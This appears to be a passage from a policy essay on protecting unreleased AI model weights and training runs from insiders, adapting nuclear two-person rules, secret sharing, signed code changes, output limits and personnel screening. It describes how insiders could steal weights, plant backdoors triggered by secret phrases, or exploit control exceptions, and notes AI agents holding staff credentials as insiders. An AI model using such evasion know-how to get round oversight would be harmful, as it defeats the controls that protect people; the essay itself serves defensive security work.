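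Anthropic's August risk report describes what may be the same event. After an outsider's tip in April, the company confirmed that a few contractors at data-labeling firms had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key, a code that lets its holder send requests to a model. The key worked for several models, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks, and the bioweapon classifiers were off. Nobody took model weights or customer data. The month, the two-week period and the contractors match Bloomberg's story. However, the news accounts don't connect the two events, and they differ from the report on how the access was gained.

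Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the people involved had already had access to the model for about two weeks, and an outsider revealed it. The rule that a second employee must approve access to weights didn't prevent this, because nobody needed the weights to use the model. A single key was enough to use one of the company's most capable models, with no second person involved who might have objected.

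### What the law requires

Two sets of rules deal directly with insiders and unreleased models. The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to maintain adequate cybersecurity. They can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code, and Meta refused.

A company that signs the code's chapter on safety and security must state which attackers its security is meant to stop, and these must include insiders. For unreleased models, the code's measures include:

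- background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to the weights or to the systems that control that access
- explicit authorization of each person and program with access, reviewed at least every six months
- a register of every device and location that stores the weights
- training staff to recognize and report insider threats

A company may replace these measures with others that achieve the same goals. The background checks are the closest either set of rules comes to the PRP's initial screening, but they lack its continuing evaluation. Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders may conflict with the code, since the people it leaves out are the ones who most need checking under the code. The company could comply by vetting them, even if it doesn't claim that its security would stop them.

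California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or transfers "by internal or external parties", and how it manages catastrophic risks from its own use of its models. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The law doesn't set a minimum for these protections, so a framework can commit the company to very little on insiders. Neither SB 53 nor the European code requires a second person to approve access.

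Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. If an employee copied an unreleased model and sold it abroad, the company might have no duty to report this under that provision until someone was hurt. On the facts Anthropic has published, outsiders' use of Mythos Preview would not have counted either.

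*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, would fill part of this gap. A company would write a risk report whenever it began using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. It would report signs of insider threats confidentially, mainly to regulators. Regulators could then compare companies without revealing to potential thieves which one was easiest to steal from.

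## Designing two-person approval for AI systems

Some AI companies already require a second employee to approve access to model weights, but having a second person sign a request form meets only a small part of the nuclear two-person rule.

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out the principle of separation of privilege, under which a mechanism that needs two keys is safer than one that needs only one. The passage, quoted in Shostack's *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege*, compares the principle to a system that fires a nuclear weapon only if two people give the correct command. Once different people hold the keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to expose the information.

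### Which acts need two people

A company can start by asking which acts would let one person cause serious harm that others couldn't easily undo. These seem the most important:

| Act | Danger if one person can do it alone | Who should approve |
|---|---|---|
| Export or copy the full weights | Nobody can recall the copy | Several people, including a senior security officer |
| Run a model without its safeguards | The user gets dangerous help | A safety specialist from another project |
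| Change a training run's code, data or rewards | The model learns a hidden loyalty or weakness | The owner of that part of the system and a reviewer from another team |
| Give someone new or longer access | That person can then do the rest | The security team and a manager outside the requester's chain of command |
| Change the approval system or its logs | The rule stops working | Security staff who don't run the system |

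RAND (2024), which defined the five security levels, recommends that each copy of the full weights require approval from several people, including a key executive such as the chief information security officer. The company would also decide in advance how many copies to allow.

Two-person approval for exports should also cover copies sent to partners. In January 2024, a model leaked from the French company Mistral. According to Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, reporting suggests that Mistral had shared the full model with a few other companies and that an employee of one of them leaked it. Once Mistral had shared the model, no approver there could have prevented the leak.

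One person should be able to stop an action alone. At Minot, the maintenance chief who knew that the pylon wasn't ready could not halt the move herself. If any employee can pause a suspicious export or training run, and restarting it takes two people, a mistaken pause wastes some computing time but does little other harm.

The Air Force allows departures from its two-person rule in emergencies, and a company will need something similar. An engineer repairing an outage at 3 a.m. could get access alone if the system immediately alerted the security team and a second person reviewed the session the next morning. This exception shouldn't cover exporting weights, because an engineer is unlikely to need to send a copy elsewhere to fix an outage.

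### The digital no-lone zone

The no-lone zone in a weapons storage bay is a physical area, but in an AI company it would be a set of permissions covering every account, program and machine through which one person could copy the weights, alter a model's training or turn off its safeguards. The zone has to include backups, test servers and cloud administrators' accounts, because a forgotten copy is as useful to a thief as the main one. RAND therefore recommends that companies prevent employees from making extra copies.

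The Air Force's definition of a violation also works well for AI systems. It depends on whether a lone person had the time and proximity to tamper, and a company can similarly consider whether a lone account had the permissions, time and bandwidth to do harm. Suppose a software fault gives one engineer sole access to a two-terabyte model for ten minutes. She could have copied 30 percent of it at a gigabyte per second, but only 0.3 percent at ten megabytes per second. The company might treat the first case as a violation and the second as a momentary lapse, without having to judge her intent.

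An engineer who gets approval at the start of a session can then do something other than what was approved. One way to guard against this is to have a partner watch the whole session, as in a nuclear weapons storage bay. RAND's measures for SL5, its highest security level, include supervised access for everyone.

A less burdensome option is to approve individual commands instead of giving an engineer access to the weights. The engineer submits the exact command, an approver reads and approves it, and the system runs it. This works for predictable jobs, such as copying a model to a new data center. Exploratory research, where each command depends on the result of the last one, needs either a partner or an interface that limits what the researcher can take out.

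### Choosing the approvers

Like members of an Air Force team, approvers should be screened, trained, designated for the task, and able to detect a wrong act promptly. Airlines have argued over what happens when the second person lacks that ability. In 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and crashed the plane into the French Alps. Canadian and American regulators then required two people in the cockpit at all times. Pedersen reports that a European pilots' association objected, partly because the second person might not know how to fly and might have had a weaker background check.

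A company should qualify approvers for particular kinds of request, as the Air Force does for particular tasks. An expert on data centers, for example, may not recognize a dangerous change to a model's rewards. An approver who doesn't understand a request can do little except click a button, whereas a flight attendant in the cockpit can at least open the door for the captain.

The system should choose an approver at random from those qualified, so that a requester can't pick a friend. It should exclude the requester's boss and subordinates, and probably anyone working to the same deadline. Approvers don't need access to the weights themselves, so a company can have many approvers without greatly increasing the number of people who could steal the weights.

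AI agents that hold staff credentials also act as insiders. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) reports a similar argument that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made in October 2026. An employee's own agent should therefore never count as the second person.

Almost every request will be legitimate, so approvers will tend to stop reading them. The company can counter this by planting bad requests among the real ones. Approvers who know that any request might be a test have a reason to read each one carefully. The company can also use the planted requests to estimate how often they miss bad ones. If approvers approve five out of 100 planted requests, the true miss rate is probably between 2 and 11 percent.

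### A worked example with 300 people

Suppose a company gives 300 people access to the weights of an unreleased model, and one person in 1,000 would steal them if given the opportunity. If each person's willingness to steal is independent of the others', the chance that the group includes at least one such person is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26 percent. Reducing the group to 30 people lowers this to about 3 percent.

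Under a two-person rule, a thief needs an accomplice or a careless approver. Reducing the group helps even more against accomplices:

| People in the group | At least one is malicious | At least two are malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 26% | 3.7% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 30 | 3.0% | 0.04% |

For SL3, RAND suggests letting up to 100 people run their own code on the weights through a channel that restricts output, up to 50 work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and up to 20 make copies. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought weights could not be secure unless a company cut the number of people with authorized access to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or impractical.

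Suppose that one of the 30 people is malicious and has no accomplice, and that approvers grant 5 percent of bad requests. If that person makes 20 bad requests and each decision is independent, the chance that at least one is granted is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

Refusals must raise an alarm. If a thief has a 5 percent chance of approval on each request, blocking further requests after the first refusal until someone investigates keeps the thief's overall chance at 5 percent. Waiting for three refusals raises it to 14 percent. The company must count each person's refusals across all approvers, projects and accounts, or the thief can start again elsewhere.

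If every refusal raises an alarm, 500 honest requests a week and a refusal rate of 2 percent would leave someone with ten refusals a week to look into. That seems manageable, but approvers may hesitate to refuse if they think it will get a colleague into trouble, just as servicemen at Bangor hesitated to report each other. It would help to let approvers send back incomplete forms for correction and to begin each inquiry with a phone call. The system should still record the corrections, since a thief could use them to learn what approvers look for.

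### Keys that need several holders

A company can encrypt the weights and divide control of the key so that any *m* of *n* people can use it together. Pedersen describes one way to do this, which Adi Shamir proposed in 1979. One of Pedersen's examples splits a secret into 20 shares. Any eight of them can recover the secret, but seven reveal nothing about it.

The simplest version uses a straight line. If the secret is 7, the company can pick the line *y* = 7 + 3*x* and give each of three people one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two points determine the line and so the secret, which is where the line crosses the vertical axis. One point alone doesn't reveal the secret, because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere. To require three people, the company uses a parabola, and to require *m* people, it uses a polynomial of degree *m* − 1. Real systems do the arithmetic with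 remainders after division by a large prime number, which keeps a single point from leaking partial information.

A higher *m* makes conspiracy harder but also makes it more likely that too few keyholders will be available. Suppose each keyholder is unreachable 10 percent of the time and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being malicious:

| Rule | Too few holders available | Enough malicious holders to misuse the key |
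|---|---|---|
| Any 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 3 in a million |
| Any 2 of 5 | 0.05% | 10 in a million |
| Any 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 1 in 100 million |

For exporting weights, requiring approval from three of five designated people looks like a good choice, since a company can usually wait a day. Restoring a failed system might justify requiring only two of the five. Relying on one person is worse for both security and availability. In 2008, Terry Childs, the only person with the passwords to San Francisco's computer network, locked the city out and at first refused to hand them over, even after he was jailed.

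ICANN, the organization that coordinates internet addresses, uses this method to protect a recovery key for the internet's naming system. At least five people must combine shares stored on smartcards, and ICANN deliberately chose keyholders from around the world, which makes coercion harder. At the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow in 1983, an insider told robbers which two guards held the keys and parts of the vault combination, and the robbers poured flammable liquid over both guards to make them cooperate. A company can make such an attack much harder by keeping its keyholders apart and their names confidential.

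Shamir's method is vulnerable when the shares are combined, because the full key then exists on one machine and whoever controls that machine could keep the key. A newer technique, the threshold signature, avoids this by having each keyholder's device produce part of a digital signature, so nobody ever assembles the key.

### Credentials, signatures, rooms and logs

After approval, the system issues a short-lived credential that works for one task on one device and expires after, say, eight hours. The API key that exposed Mythos Preview worked for about two weeks. With eight-hour credentials, the people who misused it would have needed a new one about 40 times, and each renewal would have been a chance to catch them. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* reports that OpenAI's internal approval service, AccessManager, also grants time-limited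 access.

Signed code changes protect training runs. The author and the reviewer each add a digital signature to the exact text of a change, and the training machines run only code that has both signatures. If someone alters one character after the review, the signatures no longer match. The signatures must cover data and reward settings as well as code, since an insider could use any of them to change what the model learns.

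RAND stresses that nobody should be able to bypass this check by forcing a change through, editing the files directly or exploiting a flaw. When Anthropic put its ASL-3 security standard into effect, it required signed changes in the repositories for weights and security infrastructure, but it was still working to reduce exceptions to its controls. An insider needs only one exception that covers the right system, so a company should count its exceptions and give each one an expiry date.

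A secure room is the closest physical match to the nuclear no-lone zone. RAND describes one where researchers can work freely with the weights on computers that have no outside connections, and where nobody may bring electronic devices in or out. Volkov and colleagues propose similar rooms for outside auditors, who often need full access to a model to examine it properly. They also suggest a milder measure, a locked-down laptop with a screen and keyboard but no port for copying files.

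*Security architecture*, part of a proposed standard for SL5, adds a physical limit on how fast data can leave the area that holds the weights. The limit is meant to work even if every other safeguard fails. The document also calls for two encryption devices from different suppliers on the links between sites, so that a flaw in one supplier's device doesn't defeat both.

Tamper-evident logs serve much the same purpose as the Air Force's seals. Each entry includes a short digital fingerprint of the one before it, so if someone changes an old entry, the fingerprint in the next entry no longer matches. An administrator who controlled the whole log could change an entry and recompute all the later fingerprints, so the system should regularly send the latest fingerprint to a separate organization. Like a seal, a log helps only if someone inspects it. The people who check it should not be the ones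 who approve requests or run the machines, for the same reason that custodians of seals may not install them.

After a violation, two qualified people who weren't involved should inspect the system before work resumes. They can compare the files with stored fingerprints and check the log for any file copying. RAND recommends frequently comparing the software that protects the weights with a secure, read-only reference copy.

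### Approval before the act and review after it

Requiring approval before an action can prevent harm, but it delays honest work and depends on what the approver can foresee. Reviewing the action afterward delays nobody and shows what happened, but it can't undo a theft. The choice depends mainly on whether the company can reverse the action before it does damage.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a fast review system for monitoring AI models. The same timing could apply to staff. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after monitoring flags worrying activity. Teams that receive a top-priority alert are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing as the activity it covers.

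Suppose a security team took that full hour to stop someone from copying a two-terabyte model. At one gigabyte per second, the thief would already have the whole model, while a limit of ten megabytes per second would leave them with 36 gigabytes, less than 2 percent of it. Review can protect weights only if a limit on outgoing data slows the thief down, and even then exports should need approval first.

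Changes to training need both approval beforehand and review afterward. Approvers can catch obvious problems, and if the company saves a copy of the model before each important change, it can restore that copy when a later review finds something wrong. This might lose a week's computing, but the damage is reversible until someone relies on or releases the altered model. For work without safeguards, a specialist can approve the purpose of a session and a reviewer can later read the transcript. Ordinary use is too frequent for approval and can rely on review alone.

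### Copying that nobody sees

Copying leaves the original weights in place, so a partner watching them could miss the theft. The best defense is to control the routes by which weights can leave the system and let nobody read them directly. Researchers can query a model, or even train it, through an interface that never returns the weights. The interface needs careful design because, as RAND points out, a program that reveals one weight at a time can reveal all of them if someone runs it often enough.

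For researchers who need to run their own code, RAND suggests an output allowance of, for example, one gigabyte a month, given to perhaps 50 accounts. A compressed or partial copy of a model can still be useful, so RAND advises companies to set such limits as if the model were no more than a tenth of its stored size, or 100 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. One thief would need more than eight years to take that much, but 50 people working together could do it in two months. The allowance therefore protects well against one person but much less well against a large conspiracy. RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits, which some thought extremely useful and others thought both ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

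These measures don't protect ideas very well. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and model weights, Thiergart (2025) noted that an important algorithmic secret may be only a couple of lines of code. An employee can memorize those lines and walk out, and a two-person rule can do little to prevent that. RAND (2026) has since extended its work on weights to cover these secrets.

### Researchers who need access every hour

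Missile crews and weapons technicians follow schedules, but AI researchers may want to try a new experiment every hour and can't always say in advance what it will involve. Thiergart argued that the extreme compartmentalization typical of US government programs would reduce AI companies' productivity too much.

Approvers' workload depends heavily on what needs approval. Suppose 200 researchers each make eight requests a day and each request takes an approver two minutes. Approvers would spend about 53 hours a day on them. If researchers instead got approval once a day for a defined session, the total would fall to under seven hours. If 180 of them could do their work through a safe interface that needs no daily approval, approving sessions for the other 20 would take only 40 minutes a day.

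Those figures leave out waiting time and the inconvenience of the interfaces. RAND acknowledges that much of the popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings gives users full access to the weights, so companies would have to replace or adapt it. Volkov and colleagues left open whether a secure room would slow people down by 20 percent or by a factor of ten. The objection is strong against requiring a partner for all research but weak against requiring approval for exports, which are rare enough that staff can wait.

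### Harmful changes that look harmless

Researchers have no manual to check each action against, so a competent colleague could review a change to a training run and miss that it would give the model a hidden weakness.

One option is to have two people do the work separately. Pedersen describes ISE-T, short for "I See Everything Twice", which Potter, Bellovin and Nieh designed for system administrators. Two administrators each make the same change on their own copy of the system, and the change takes effect only if the results match. When the researchers asked users to install back doors, no two users chose the same kind and location, so the system detected them all. The second administrator only has to do the job honestly and doesn't have to recognize sabotage.

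But the method doubles the labor, and two conspirators could agree to insert the same back door. It also fails if the instructions are harmful. Two honest engineers told to load a poisoned data set will both load it, just as the crews at Minot all worked from the same wrong schedule. A company would probably use duplicate work only for a few critical settings and, for the rest, have people who don't know what changed test the finished model.

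An AI company may also have to choose reviewers differently from the Air Force, which bars people with special knowledge of unauthorized detonation from its two-person teams. The company would probably want reviewers who have studied how to hide sabotage, because reviewers have no correct procedure to check changes against. It could limit the danger from their expertise by not letting them make changes themselves. Even so, a change that affects the model only when it receives a secret phrase might pass both expert review and testing. Two-person approval is much less reliable against this kind of sabotage than against theft.

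### Executives who overrule approvers

The two-person rule doesn't bind the president, whose sole authority allows a decision within minutes during an attack. No comparable emergency would require an AI company's chief executive to export model weights alone, so the president's exemption doesn't justify a similar one for the executive.

The greater difficulty is that executives can fire the people who refuse them. Some of the attack methods RAND lists involve the cooperation of an organization's own leaders. RAND's rule for copying weights makes a senior executive's approval necessary but not sufficient, which is a good start. The software should not let any account override a refusal. Replacing a keyholder should require the other keyholders' consent and a delay of perhaps a week, and the board should be notified automatically of any attempt to get around the rule.

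A chief executive could still replace the security team over several months and order engineers to rebuild the system. The rule would make this slow and visible, and many people would have to cooperate. For stronger protection, a company could require an outside auditor's key share for every export, but the auditor could then block legitimate exports too.

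## Reliability screening for AI company staff

Two-person approval depends on the reliability of the people who give it, so an AI company also has to decide whom to trust with its keys, clusters and training runs. Most steps of the military's Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) have a civilian equivalent, but a private employer can't read an applicant's whole medical file, order routine polygraph tests, or use military law to punish an engineer for failing to report concerns about a colleague.

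### The Energy Department's program for civilians

The closest model is the Human Reliability Program (HRP), which the Department of Energy runs for people who work with nuclear explosives and bomb material. It covers private contractors' staff as well as the department's own. eCFR's *Human Reliability Program*, the government's online text of the rule, gives the version in force on 10 July 2026. It applies to four kinds of job:

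- jobs with access to the largest category of bomb material, or that involve moving or protecting it
- jobs that involve working with, protecting or moving nuclear explosives or certain parts
- jobs that give access to information about weaknesses in the protection of nuclear shipments
- other jobs that could do serious harm to national security, if a senior official approves

Before nominating a job of the last kind, a manager must consider whether stricter physical or administrative controls would make screening unnecessary and, if so, use them where practicable. AI companies should copy this rule, because removing access someone doesn't need is usually cheaper than investigating that person every year.

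Each member needs a Q clearance, the Energy Department's equivalent of Top Secret. Every year, four things happen:

1. The supervisor reviews the member's reliability from personal knowledge.
2. A doctor examines the member, and a psychologist conducts an interview. A written psychological test is also due at entry and every third year.
3. A management official evaluates those results together with random drug and alcohol tests.
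4. A security specialist reviews the member's security file.

The HRP's yearly interview is close to the regular psychiatric evaluation that Abrams wanted for the PRP. The HRP is also less strict about past hallucinogen use. It requires five years without the drugs and no flashbacks, while the PRP disqualifies past users for life.

A supervisor who reasonably believes a member is unreliable must take that person off HRP duties at once. The member gets written notice within five business days, and temporary removal is not in itself grounds for cutting pay or benefits. If the site's senior federal manager later revokes the certification, the member has 20 working days to ask for reconsideration or for a hearing before an administrative judge. At the hearing, the member can bring a lawyer and call and cross-examine witnesses. Either side can then ask an under secretary to review the judge's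 decision.

The member may still have a poor chance of winning. They must show that the revocation was clearly erroneous or that extraordinary circumstances justify recertification, and the judge must resolve any doubt in favor of security. But at the hearing, the department must defend its reasons to someone outside the member's chain of command.

### What US law allows a private employer to ask

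The US *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* generally bars private employers from asking staff or applicants to take a lie detector test. It also bars employees from waiving that protection by contract, except in a written settlement of a legal dispute.

The exceptions to the federal ban on lie-detector tests by employers are narrow. Under *29 U.S.C. § 2006* (2024), the federal government may test employees of Defense Department contractors for counterintelligence purposes. The government might therefore test staff at an AI company with a Pentagon contract even where the company itself could not. The same section also lets an employer request a test while investigating a specific loss, if it has reasonable grounds to suspect the employee and states them in writing.

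The Americans with Disabilities Act limits medical questions and exams differently at three stages. Before a job offer, an employer may not ask about disabilities or require a medical exam. After an offer, it may require an exam if everyone entering that kind of job has to take one. Once people are at work, medical questions must be job-related and consistent with business necessity. Tests for illegal drugs don't count as medical exams. A company that wanted yearly psychological interviews would have to justify them itself, whereas an Energy Department contractor can cite a federal rule that requires them.

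For credit and criminal checks by an outside agency, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the applicant's written permission. If the employer means to reject someone because of the report, it must first provide a copy. California, where most of the leading AI companies are based, adds its own limits:

- Employers may use credit reports only for certain kinds of job, including some with access to trade secrets.
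- Most employers may not ask about convictions until they have made a conditional offer.
- They generally may not consider an arrest that did not lead to a conviction.

A PRP certifying official, by contrast, can weigh allegations that never led to a charge, like the one against the submarine technician at Bangor. A California company would have had difficulty learning of that allegation or acting on it.

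A company can't simply copy the PRP's citizens-only rule either. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination by national origin, and immigration law bars employers from rejecting refugees and many permanent residents because of their citizenship status. Both laws make exceptions for security requirements that the government imposes, but not for those a company sets itself.

British and EU law also restrict screening. British employers can't ask most health questions before making a job offer. National security vetting is exempt, but a company can't obtain it for its staff without an official sponsor. The EU's data protection law allows private employers to process criminal records only where EU or national law authorizes it. An AI company that follows the EU's voluntary code on background checks may therefore have to run different checks in France and Ireland.

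### Adapting the steps of the PRP

A company can sort jobs by access and technical knowledge, as the military does. Knowledge is harder to handle at an AI company, because it may be the thing worth stealing. RAND notes that know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people, so a company can't secure it in one place. At OpenAI, anyone with access to the main code repository could see the details of many unrelated projects, according to five people quoted in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps its weights and much of its most sensitive work elsewhere, under strict controls. A company with one large repository can either screen everyone who reads it or divide it up, which leaves far fewer people to screen.

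**Background checks.** A background check should begin by confirming the person's identity. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in a filing before its stock market listing, said it expected people to keep applying for jobs under false identities. The employer can then verify past jobs and degrees, and look for undisclosed business interests.

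A check at hiring soon goes out of date. In October 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) says that he had worked there since July 2025 and that OpenAI determined the recorder had been in place since about 28 September 2026. These are allegations, but the dates can be used to test a screening schedule. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that drafts security standards for AI companies, proposes rescreening people every 13 months in the most sensitive jobs and every 18 months in the least sensitive. Someone hired in July 2025 would be due for rescreening in August 2026 on the 13-month schedule, shortly before the recorder was put in place, but not until January 2027 on the 18-month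 schedule.

A trained interviewer from outside the candidate's team could ask about debts, outside work, foreign funding and attempts by others to pressure the candidate. Everyone in the same category should get the same questions, whatever their nationality. The interviewer can also tell candidates whom to call if someone offers them money or threatens them, which may prevent more harm than the candidates' answers do.

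For monitoring staff, logs of work systems are likely to be more useful than another credit report. According to AsiaOne, prosecutors allege that an OpenAI engineer used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, and that he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him. A log could have recorded the searches, though they might have looked innocent at the time.

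Contacts outside work are harder to see. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports an allegation that a Saudi military official bought the plane tickets the engineer's wife and son used to leave the country. A jury convicted a former Google engineer who had applied to a Chinese government talent plan, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. A company can require staff in sensitive jobs to declare such offers. A spy won't comply, but the rule might lead an honest employee to report a strange offer soon after receiving it.

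**Suspension without blame.** When a company suspends someone, it should remove their access immediately but keep paying them and let their stock awards continue to vest, since these can be worth more than an engineer's salary. If a company screens 300 people and suspends 3 percent of them each year for two weeks, it loses only 18 weeks of work out of about 14,400, or roughly an eighth of one percent. The Air Force lost much more because it automatically suspended people for ordinary medical care.

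A company could let a person appeal a screening decision by giving them written reasons and a hearing within, say, 20 working days, before a panel with at least one member from outside the company. Few AI companies would want to argue with a leading researcher in front of an outsider, but without an appeal a manager could use the program to remove a rival.

### Three options

Some people in the AI industry already support company-run vetting. Constantin reports that Anthropic told the Financial Times it uses strict personnel vetting and insider-risk monitoring, and that the company has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its own employees. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes five tiers of vetting. The lowest requires baseline checks and an ordinary confidentiality agreement. The top two add verified interviews with the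 person and with references, and people in the highest tier also face intensive monitoring and restrictions after they leave. Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, though they don't necessarily endorse all of it.

A company can start such a program without waiting for the government, include foreign staff, and adjust the checks to each job, but its investigators can't search intelligence files. Thiergart and colleagues consider their tiers the closest private companies can get to a government clearance, and leave open whether that is enough against the most capable states.

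Government clearances for selected posts would fill that gap. The SL5 Task Force thinks a formal partnership with the government would provide the strongest assurance, though the partnership might need new legal authority. Nevo, who led RAND's work on model weights, includes personnel security in the national program he proposes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, argued in September 2025 that a secure AI program needs cleared staff to build, test and monitor it. The site would profit from such a policy, but its argument is somewhat persuasive for the few people who could export a whole model.

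The government has so far offered something more modest. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed defense, energy and intelligence officials to develop partnerships with willing AI companies within 120 days. These partnerships may include help with vetting staff.

Clearances are also slow. At a March 2026 meeting of a federal advisory committee on industrial security, an industry representative complained that decisions were taking longer (NISPPAC 2026). LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) found existing clearance procedures inadequate for bringing outside AI experts into government quickly during a crisis. A company that needed to replace a keyholder within a week would have a similar problem.

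Clearances would also give officials influence over who builds AI. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI, warns that decisions about access to advanced models are moving from open politics into national security. An official who can withdraw a chief scientist's clearance can pressure the company without a new law or a public reason.

The remaining option is to have no reliability program and rely on ordinary hiring checks and technical security. Companies seem to choose this more often than people argue for it. Will DePue, who left OpenAI in April 2026, was describing AI leaders' incentives when he wrote that they "can't sacrifice velocity for security", and AsiaOne doesn't report that he approved of those incentives.

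A limit on the data that can leave a company's systems stops spies, blackmailed engineers and careless ones alike, while screening stops only the people it identifies. OpenAI reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026, which may well have done more good than the same effort spent on screening interviews. But technical controls protect least against the people who administer them.

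A company can use different options for different staff. Ordinary security is probably enough for most, and company-run vetting suits the small group who could do the most damage. Government help makes most sense as an extra check on that group, with full clearances only for people who need classified information.

### Foreign talent

About 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad as of July 2023, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. A citizens-only rule would exclude fewer than that, because some of them are now citizens and others are Americans who studied abroad, but it would still be very damaging.

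Such a rule took effect in June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person, including employees, access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls 18 days later.

Just Security recommends judging people by their contacts and conduct rather than their nationality. Under one existing export rule, nationality alone doesn't bar someone from controlled military information. Companies can screen for regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals, and business ties there. Most staff would need only basic checks, with the most thorough checks for the few who could move raw model weights.

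This is much fairer than a ban, but it still affects people of some national origins more than others. A researcher whose parents live in Shanghai will have continuing contacts in China that a colleague from Ohio probably won't. The company should therefore treat contacts as a reason to ask questions, and reject someone only for a specific concern, such as hidden payments. Recording how often the program removes people of each national origin would also help.

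Export controls may still require a company to keep some foreign employees away from tests designed to produce weapons information, however trustworthy they are. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign employee inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, and US policy is to deny Chinese nationals licenses for military technical data.

California's disclosure law generally gives job applicants the right to see an outside investigator's report on them. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told senators that this can prevent checks for foreign influence. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation. That would protect sources, but the employee would find it very hard to appeal against evidence that neither they nor the company had seen. An independent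 reviewer with a security clearance should at least be able to read it.

### Dissent and whistleblowing

Managers can use a reliability program to remove a critic on grounds that appear legitimate. The HRP's list of concerns includes hostility toward authority and failure to follow work directives, and the PRP removed thousands of people for poor attitude or motivation. A safety researcher who keeps objecting to a launch could fit either description.

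AI companies have particular reason to protect staff who raise safety and security concerns. AsiaOne reports that OpenAI staff warned executives and the board about weak security before ChatGPT came out, and that some concluded management cared more about keeping up with competitors. Researchers' warnings have also reached Congress, as Business Standard describes in *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). A reliability program that silenced such staff could make a company less safe even if it caught a thief.

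California's SB 53 protects some safety staff who report catastrophic dangers, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. A company could go further by leaving attitude and loyalty out of its screening criteria and stating that criticism and lawful disclosures never count against anyone. It should also let an outside reviewer examine any suspension that follows a complaint. People may still hesitate to speak if the office that runs the reporting channel also monitors their messages, so different staff should handle reporting and monitoring.

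### Rare acts and the duty to report

Screening predicts sabotage poorly because saboteurs are so rare that nearly everyone it flags will be harmless. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's report on nuclear facilities, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Insider Threat Mitigation* (2026), describes insider threats as subtle and adaptive, with little data to learn from. It suggests that AI could monitor many systems around the clock, but more monitoring doesn't supply the missing examples of real sabotage. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a British paper on personnel security, also describes the risks from human insiders as hard to understand and manage.

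Screening can still be worthwhile if the company uses it to find more common problems, such as a false identity, a conflict of interest, serious debt or an approach from a foreign government. The company should treat each flag as a reason to investigate, and never give anyone unsupervised access to model weights on the basis of a pass.

A company also can't punish staff for staying silent the way the military can. An engineer can resign and may start at a rival the next week, because California voids most noncompete agreements. But military discipline didn't prevent silence about exam cheating at Malmstrom.

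The HRP requires civilian contractor staff to report concerns, and the main penalty for not reporting is loss of certification. An AI company could likewise make access to sensitive systems conditional on reporting, but it would probably learn more if reports helped the people they were about. Someone who reports that a friend is drinking heavily or being blackmailed should be able to expect that the friend will get help and stay on salary.

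### Sorting five jobs

A company could adapt the Personnel Reliability Program's two categories, critical and controlled. A critical job would let someone copy a model's weights, change its training or disable its safeguards, or direct others to do so. A controlled job would include none of those powers, but would involve access to a model without safeguards or guarding access to models. All other jobs would need only ordinary hiring checks.

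| Job | What the person can do | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster engineer | Administer machines that hold the weights | Critical |
| Chief executive | Order exports and fire people who refuse | Critical |
| Biology safety tester | Question an unreleased model with its filters off | Controlled |
| Data center guard | Let people reach the machines | Controlled |
| Data-labeling contractor | Rate answers from a model with its filters on | None |

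The cluster engineer's level of screening is easy to decide, because she has both the access and the skill to hide a theft. She gets a full background check, an interview, a yearly review and rescreening every 13 months.

Screening should include the chief executive, who may have no password to the weights and little idea how to copy them but can order staff to export a model. The PRP similarly treats anyone who can indirectly cause a launch as holding a critical position. Since no subordinate can judge the chief executive freely, the board should hire an outside firm to do this screening.

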